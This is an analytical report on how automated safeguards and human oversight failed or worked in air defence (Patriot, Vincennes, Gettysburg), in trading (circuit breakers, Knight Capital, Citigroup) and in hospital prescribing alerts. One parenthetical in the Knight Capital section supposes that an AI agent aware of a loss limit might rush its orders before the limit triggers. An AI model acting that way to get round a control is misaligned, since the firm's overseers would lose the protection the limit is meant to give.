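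About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the same battalion came close to shooting down the other F/A-18 in the pair. That jet's symbol had also changed to a ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch. Riggs's sources said that the battery's officers had more time, waited to examine the flight data, and held fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters because it thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more shootdowns, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley notes that it was lucky Iraq fired no more of them.

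### Were poorly trained crews to blame?

Hawley argues that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". A soldier at the console may have the power to stop an engagement but not know when to use it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, say that humans have "positive human control" only if they make firing decisions through conscious problem solving rather than by uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation.

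There is good evidence that Patriot crews were poorly trained. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them through rote drills. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised giving such a lethal system to crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but training did not cover this. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

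Better training might have saved the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile normally needs an aircraft to launch it, and Iraq's air force flew no combat missions in the war. A crew that had practised handling false alarms might have asked where the missile had come from, or waited a few more seconds. Training would also have helped the officer who did not realise that "ready" meant "fire".

But training does not explain everything. The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the Tornado's IFF, the missing codes, the battery's isolation and the planned flight routes. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. Even an expert in that control station would have seen an unidentified object heading straight for the radar and would have had no direct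 line to headquarters.

The southern battery's decision also counts against the strongest form of Hawley's claim. Its crew belonged to the same battalion as the crew that fired and probably had similar training, but they did not act like part of the machine. The day after the shootdown, according to Riggs, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Nobody could have retrained them overnight, but they now had a reason to doubt the screen.

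I would amend the claim to say that a crew's approval adds little unless the crew has a reason to doubt the machine, something to check it against and enough time to check. Training mainly supplies the reason to doubt. Riggs also mentions hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and crews cannot have fired on more than a handful of them. Crews presumably chose to hold fire on some of the others, though some tracks may never have met Patriot's conditions for firing.

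In his 2007 report, Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. In his view, the operators largely did what the Army had taught them.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's automated system. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

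The ship's Aegis system linked its radar, computers and missiles. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. But crew members in the ship's combat information centre had reported that it was descending towards them and had labelled it an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had read a military IFF code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

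Captain Will Rogers had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, all while directing a gun battle. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no reply. Fogarty's report attributed the misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit new information to the attack they are expecting. The displays made misreading easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read successive numbers from a small display and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

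The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby and also tracked Flight 655, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. As with the two Patriot batteries, a second crew looking at much the same object reached a better conclusion, though this time the second crew had the advantage of not being in a gun battle.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines Flight 655 alongside Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said the air-defence crew near Tehran had failed to realign their radar after moving it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. They also said the operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission.

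### Do the Navy's methods work better than the Army's?

Aegis can also fire automatically, but the Navy gives crews more control over when it does. Paul Scharre, a former soldier and defence analyst, compares the two systems in *Army of None* (2018). An Aegis crew can write rules in advance for which kinds of target the ship may engage and how much human approval each requires. The captain decides when to activate these rules, and a physical switch can block the missiles from firing. Patriot operators in 2003 could do little more than choose between two modes.

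The Navy and the Army also train their crews differently. Scharre describes Aegis crews rehearsing these rules and treating the automation as a way of carrying out the captain's intentions. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the Navy paid for years of research on how teams make decisions under stress. According to Hawley, the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews after 1991. After the 2003 shootdowns, it added checks before firing, included similar incidents in training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and soldiers left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

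This comparison favours the Navy, but the case of the cruiser *Gettysburg* suggests that the Navy's advantage may offer little protection in a difficult engagement. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the *Gettysburg* was helping to defend the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles. The ship fired at two of the jets about a minute apart. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

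The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently without the people on watch knowing. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also suffered repeated outages. Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and a radar plane overhead was also having problems. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which affected other ships.

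The investigation still held the captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and that the captain had lost his understanding of the situation and the crew could not help him regain it. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the rest of its group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames this lack of joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that others did not intervene strongly enough.

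Others in the group did notice. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and that someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An order could hardly have saved the first jet, but the crew had targeted a third jet, and only their restraint or luck kept them from firing on it.

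American forces have lost more aircraft to friendly fire in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack on 1 March, and that all six aircrew survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reporting that a Kuwaiti fighter probably fired the missiles, which would mean this was not another Patriot accident. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots have claimed their intrusion into Kuwaiti airspace caused the confusion.

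On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft targeted the jet by mistake. If these early accounts are right, both incidents began with a fighter crew, not an automated ground battery.

### Would more automation or more manual control have helped?

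| Incident | Main error | Full automation | More manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Computer's label wrong, IFF silent | Probably the same result | Better if the crew had waited |
| F-16, 2003 | Pilot mistook the battery for an enemy | Already automatic; might or might not have fired | A crew at the console could have released the radar lock |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track, misunderstood order | Probably the same result | Probably better |
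| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Probably better, depending on the firing rules | Already manual |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF failing, captain lost track of the situation | Probably no better | Already under human control |

Nobody can rerun these incidents, so whether a computer would have done better than the crews is a matter of judgement. On the *Vincennes*, a computer programmed not to fire on climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared Flight 655. A computer programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings might have shot it down. On the *Gettysburg*, a computer would have had the same faulty identification data as the crew.

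The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot, which is an appropriate response to the 2003 accidents. But it also accepted that Patriot would have to run largely automatically in a heavy missile attack, so no single setting suits both situations. Government Executive quotes an Army briefing advising commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units" and interprets this as advice against automatic mode. The phrase may instead refer to batteries cut off from headquarters, which is how the British inquiry uses "autonomous". Those batteries would need a radio link, which a change of mode would not provide.

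A short automatic check might have been enough to save the F/A-18. A computer can compare an object's speed with that of a ballistic missile far faster than an operator can open the relevant display, and it can hold fire if the two do not match. The check would not have helped if interference had corrupted the speed data too, but it would have barely delayed firing at a real missile.

CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, argues from battlefield experience that human control over only the trigger does not adequately protect civilians. The same applies to friendly aircraft. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off. That test would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault in time to warn the batteries on its route home.

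## Do trading halts and warnings stop runaway trading?

For decades, stock exchanges have tried to stop runaway trading by automatically halting the market when prices fall far enough. Banks and brokers also rely on warnings, which work only if a person reads them and acts. Exchanges and firms log events to the second, so the effects of each safeguard are easier to see than they were in air defence.

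### Market-wide halts and the magnet effect

The United States adopted market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after share prices fell by almost 23% on one day the previous October. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the halts were meant to give traders time to think clearly. Supporters expected them to keep a panic from pushing prices lower than the news justified, but not to change the direction of prices.

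The rule now follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) sets out the thresholds. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes.

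The prospect of a halt could also cause the fall that the halt is supposed to interrupt. Suppose an investor needs to sell a large holding today and would normally spread the sales over several hours to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt looks likely, the investor may sell everything at once. If enough investors do the same, their sales push the index to the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994.

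A newer model by Hui Chen of MIT and three co-authors reaches a similar result in a different way, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors cannot sell during a halt, no matter what news arrives, so holding shares becomes riskier as a halt approaches. Some investors sell to avoid that risk, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The pressure to sell grows as the market nears the threshold.

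Researchers disagree about how often traders rush to trade before an expected halt. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed results, for several reasons. Market-wide halts are so rare that most studies examine single stocks or futures. Many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show a rush lasting a few minutes. Exchanges also have different rules, so a result from one may not apply to another.

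### Five seconds in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One cause was a fund manager's algorithm selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

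The share market had no equivalent pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that futures and shares had fallen almost together until the pause, when futures stopped falling and shares kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing is some evidence that the pause helped.

Five seconds gives a person very little time to notice a halt, think about it and change strategy. The official report, quoted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), suggests that pauses give people time to reassess and allow "algorithms to reset their parameters". CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) describes participants using the pause to enter, change or cancel orders. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller changing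 its strategy.

An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* says members thought five seconds might be too short after major news, when traders may need to work out what it means. CME still uses short automatic pauses. Interactive Brokers records that several of them interrupted trading in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the announcement of a tariff pause.

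### Pausing one stock at a time

After the flash crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks. At first, trading in a stock paused when its price changed by more than 10% within five minutes. In April 2013, regulators began phasing in a replacement rule, which pauses a stock when its price moves more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. Traders can still place and cancel orders during a pause, but the exchange fills no orders until trading resumes.

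Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tried to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price movement that triggered it. They compared how trading changed around 195 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with how it changed around 1,755 sharp price movements in the same stocks from before the pause rule existed. They matched each pause with movements in the same direction.

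For about 30 minutes after a pause, volatility (how much the price jumps around) was roughly twice as high as it would have been without one. It was also higher in the half-hour before the pause, which fits the magnet effect. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept, widened too, making trading more expensive.

But the pauses did tend to stop prices from running further in the same direction. Some traders began placing orders against the trend even before a pause, but only once the rule was in place. Hautsch and Horvath think the prospect of a pause protected these traders from losses if the price suddenly moved against them. More such orders arrived once trading stopped, and the prices implied by the waiting orders settled quickly. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that having a pause mattered more than how long it lasted.

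The comparison may exaggerate the rise in volatility. The earlier price movements had to exceed only 5%, while the first version of the rule required more than 10%. Larger movements might have led to more volatility even without a pause.

### When the orders did not come back

On the morning of 24 August 2015, halting trading in individual securities failed to steady many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. No halts occurred in 80% of such products.

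Many of the shares held by the funds had not begun trading because other safeguards had delayed their opening on the New York Stock Exchange, which made the funds harder to value. This cannot fully explain the swings, because a fund that tracked Nasdaq shares also swung violently even though all of those shares had opened on time.

Buyers were also missing. The exchange's chief operating officer, quoted in Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*, said that orders to trade at any available price rose sixfold while market makers withdrew. Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and profit from the difference between the two prices. Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage, told regulators that these firms often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading after a halt. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records his view that their absence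 kept the cycle of halts going.

Market makers may be least willing to buy when the whole market is falling. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) examines firms that have formally committed to offering both to buy and to sell. These firms bought when selling was concentrated in one stock, but when several stocks fell together, they added to the selling and left slower traders to buy.

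A halt may still protect the rest of the market. Brugler and Linton found that suspending a stock might not improve trading in that stock, but did limit the spread of disorderly trading to other stocks when the market was falling. When the market was rising, suspensions had the opposite effect.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the market had closed for the day. On 7 January, the halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with about a minute of trading between them. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days.

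Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second futures data from this period. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders demanded more immediate trades, but the supply of waiting orders did not grow to match. The researchers found no link between jumps and distance from the threshold in a comparison period without the rule, even though the index made a similarly large move then.

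That is fairly direct evidence of a magnet effect, but it comes from only four days. Jian and colleagues tested for three forms of the effect and found only one, with no increase in ordinary volatility or in the chance of a further small fall.

The design probably made matters worse because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, traders knew that a small further fall would trap them until the next day. In the United States, the gap is six points. Chen argues that volatile markets like China's need wider thresholds.

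### March 2020

The US market-wide rule had halted trading only once before 2020. In 2020 it did so four times in ten days, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Start of the 15-minute halt | S&P 500's change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

Exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts in the MWCB Working Group and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, so independent evidence matters.

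The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* describes a study of companies near the cutoff for S&P 500 membership. The study compared trading before and after halts and found that conditions generally improved, with no sign of a magnet effect. Investment Executive reports that it also found wider spreads afterwards. One weakness is that the federation represents exchanges. A more basic one is that halts begin when selling is especially intense, so conditions might have improved anyway. Companies just outside the index can't serve as a comparison group for this, because their trading stopped at the same moment.

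*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. It found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first. The single-stock pauses that Hautsch and Horvath studied had similarly mixed effects.

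Chen and his co-authors tested their model on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market approached a threshold, and rose faster the closer it came. The model predicts this, but markets often become more volatile as they fall, whether or not a halt is near. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the March halts, and told Vereckey that it "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

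Kodres thought the magnet effect was at work in March, because prices appeared to fall faster as they neared 7%. But 16 March is a poor example. The index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its companies had completed their opening auctions. Investors might have rushed to sell overnight, but there was no time for a rush during the session. Prices slid again in the last 35 minutes, but fear of the 13% halt cannot explain that slide, because a 13% fall could no longer trigger a halt by then.

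The magnet effect seems real in some markets, especially when thresholds are tight. But it probably did not cause most of the falls in March 2020, since the pandemic gave investors enough reason to sell.

### Do people reflect, or do orders return?

The evidence favours the view that halts work by giving orders time to return, rather than by giving people time to think. In the flash crash, a five-second halt was long enough for buyers to come back, even though the algorithm that had started much of the selling continued. In August 2015, five-minute halts gave people far more time to think, but many market makers stayed away and trading was halted repeatedly. In China, a 15-minute halt gave investors time to conclude that they should sell before the market closed.

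The two explanations, that halts give investors time to reflect and that they give orders time to arrive, overlap because an investor who reflects may decide to place an order. The people who bought stocks that had fallen sharply after the March 2020 halts may have used the 15 minutes to reconsider. Randomly varying the length of pauses could show which explanation matters more. If it is reflection, longer pauses should work better, particularly after complicated news. If the main problem is missing orders, a pause should last only until enough of them have arrived.

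Exchanges have already made one such change. After March 2020, CME began reopening its share-index futures five minutes before a market-wide halt ends, which lets futures traders establish a price before share trading resumes.

Nobody has to diagnose the problem during a trading halt. People choose the threshold that triggers it beforehand and decide afterwards whether to resume trading. Firms that rely on warnings ask much more of their staff.

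### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installed code for a new type of order on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete function called Power Peg, which the new orders would activate by mistake. Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it would keep trading.

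On 1 August, Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), an internal system began emailing staff at about 8:01 a.m. It sent 97 messages naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

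After trading began at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also could not stop orders. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept running, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, the router had made four million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

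An automatic limit could have prevented nearly all of this. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when their losses grew too large, but it had not connected one to the router.

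Such a limit would also have avoided the main objection to market-wide halts. It would have interrupted one firm, leaving everyone else free to trade, and a faulty router has no reason to hurry its orders because a limit is near. (An AI agent that knows about a limit might.)

People could still have helped earlier. The SEC thought that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missing code and prevented the accident. That reviewer would have had days to compare eight servers, while the staff on 1 August had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault as the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

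### Citigroup, 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London received warnings designed to stop a bad order. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader then checked the order's value in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used an index price of −1 instead of $7,684.40. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

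At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode them without reading the whole list. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup, adds that the warning about the total value was at the bottom. A trader who reached it would have learned only that the software could not calculate the total, because of the same missing data.

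A final confirmation box then showed the correct value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The *Final Notice* (2024) from the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, traces each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Needed a person to act at the time? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissible warnings in the pop-up | Yes | Trader overrode them |
| Hard stops on very large individual orders | No | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
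| Final confirmation box | Yes | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | No | Rejected seven orders worth $7 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | No | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Yes | Did not alert the trader |
| Trader's check of a separate risk screen | Yes | Trader cancelled the remaining orders |

The monitoring teams had plenty of signals. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices fell, that desk called colleagues and searched the news for the cause, but did not at first suspect Citigroup. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

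The trader found the mistake partly by luck. At 9:07, the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown that Citigroup had a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead, it showed a bet of $800 million against European shares, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

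By the time the trader cancelled the remaining orders, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. Another $24.6 billion of orders could still have traded. If they had lost money at the same rate, the cancellation saved more than $800 million, though further suspensions might have reduced those losses anyway. The trader who had overridden the warnings thus made the most valuable human intervention of the morning. Information from a separate source helped the trader, as it had helped the missile-warning officers, and there was time to use it because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day.

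A hard stop on the order's total value would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but Citigroup had not introduced it in London. The pop-up instead showed the trader hundreds of lines of text and let the trader decide whether to proceed, much as hospitals let clinicians click past prescribing alerts.

The automatic controls also depended on people to set them sensibly. One control suspended a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had loosened its limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On the day of the accident, it suspended only eight orders. Within two weeks, Citigroup had restored the 5% limit, cut the maximum for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and given London the $4 billion hard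 stop.

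## Do clinical alerts protect patients when clinicians can dismiss them?

When a hospital doctor orders a drug, prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. The doctor then decides whether the alert matters. Like the Citigroup trader's pop-up, most of these alerts let the user carry on after a click or two.

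Suppose a doctor wants to treat an infection with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The patient already takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. The software finds warfarin on the patient's medication list and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another antibiotic, or override the alert by picking a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor as recommended". If the doctor overrides the alert, the order goes to a pharmacist, who may see the same warning and assume the doctor has already thought about it.

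The override may be sensible, for example, if no other antibiotic would work and the doctor plans to test the patient's blood often and adjust the warfarin. But the doctor may also have dismissed the alert by reflex, and the hospital's log would look the same.

### How often do clinicians dismiss alerts, and should they?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

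These high override rates do not prove harm. Suppose five of 100 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who accepts those five and overrides the other 95 has caught every danger. A doctor who accepts ten harmless alerts and overrides the other 90 has a lower override rate but has missed all five dangers. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government health agency, the vast majority of prescribing alerts have no clinical importance, and clinicians should usually ignore them.

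Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to review patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. The share judged appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. The figures in the table come from Nanji and colleagues' 2014 study of American outpatients, which Poly and colleagues include in their review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

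| What the alert warned about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they made about eleven times as many inappropriate overrides with the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

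Judges in different studies may have applied different standards for appropriate overrides, even though judges within the same study usually agreed closely. In two studies of intensive care that both began in 2016, the judges approved 82% of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts in one and none in the other. The Saudi study also found that allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately, the opposite of the American result. A hospital will have to check its own records to decide which alerts to remove.

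Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. Another study, which PSNet summarises, reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert at one institution and found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms.

### The San Francisco overdose, 2013

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but he took 38½. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

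The mistake began when a pharmacist asked the resident doctor to correct the dose in her order to 160 milligrams, or one tablet, according to a review of the book, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark*. She typed 160, but the software had kept the unit from her original order, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It therefore multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, about 38.5 kilograms, which produced a dose of more than six grams.

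The software warned the prescriber that the dose was far too high, and she overrode the warning. ALiEM, a medical education site, suggests she did so because most of the alerts she had seen were unnecessary. Colleagues had told her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The pharmacist then approved the order despite the alerts. The order had the right number but the wrong unit, and Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected to see.

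Next, a robot packed the tablets in sealed, barcoded packets. The nurse had doubts about the dose, but the barcode system confirmed that the packets matched the order. The boy took the tablets one by one. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he became anxious and mildly confused and felt "numb all over". He then had a seizure, but he recovered.

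The order went through a doctor, a pharmacist, a robot and a nurse, but the robot and the barcode scanner could only check that the tablets matched the order, which was itself wrong. The nurse was the last person who could judge whether the dose made sense, and the scanner's confirmation seems to have outweighed her doubts. Wachter thinks hospitals need a culture in which anyone can halt a treatment that looks wrong without being punished for it.

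The software helped cause this error and failed to stop it. Wachter told Seegert's audience that a handwritten order would simply have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. He still does not want to go back to paper. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says, "Today we are far safer with computers than without them."

### Is alert fatigue the right explanation?

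Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue, though it is the obvious explanation for the resident's click and people often use it to explain high override rates. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

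Ray and colleagues propose a better measure: establish how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then look for a sustained fall from that baseline that other causes cannot explain. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would at least distinguish doctors who have stopped reading alerts from those who read them and rightly dismiss them.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If doctors dismiss alerts because there are too many, removing the useless ones should help. If they dismiss drug-interaction alerts because they underestimate the danger, removing alerts could make things worse, and explaining the risk more clearly would be more useful. Ray and colleagues favour the second explanation for the American outpatient figures, arguing that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert. I don't find that decisive, since doctors could easily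 tire of one type of alert that keeps proving irrelevant and still read the others.

There is some evidence that the number of alerts affects how often clinicians override them more than being busy does. PSNet summarises a study in which primary care clinicians were more likely to override alerts when a patient had several of them, but their overall workload made no difference.

### Do alerts improve care on average?

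*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. The systems included prescription warnings and reminders to order tests or give vaccines. On average, they raised the share of patients who received recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 17. For prescribing, the gain was 4.4 points.

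The effect on patients' health was much smaller. Thirty of the trials reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median improvement was 0.3 points. In at least a quarter of those trials, patients did slightly worse with the system. A change in what doctors order is therefore weak evidence of a benefit to patients. Still, an inexpensive warning that prevented one death in several thousand prescriptions would be worth having, even though it would barely change these averages.

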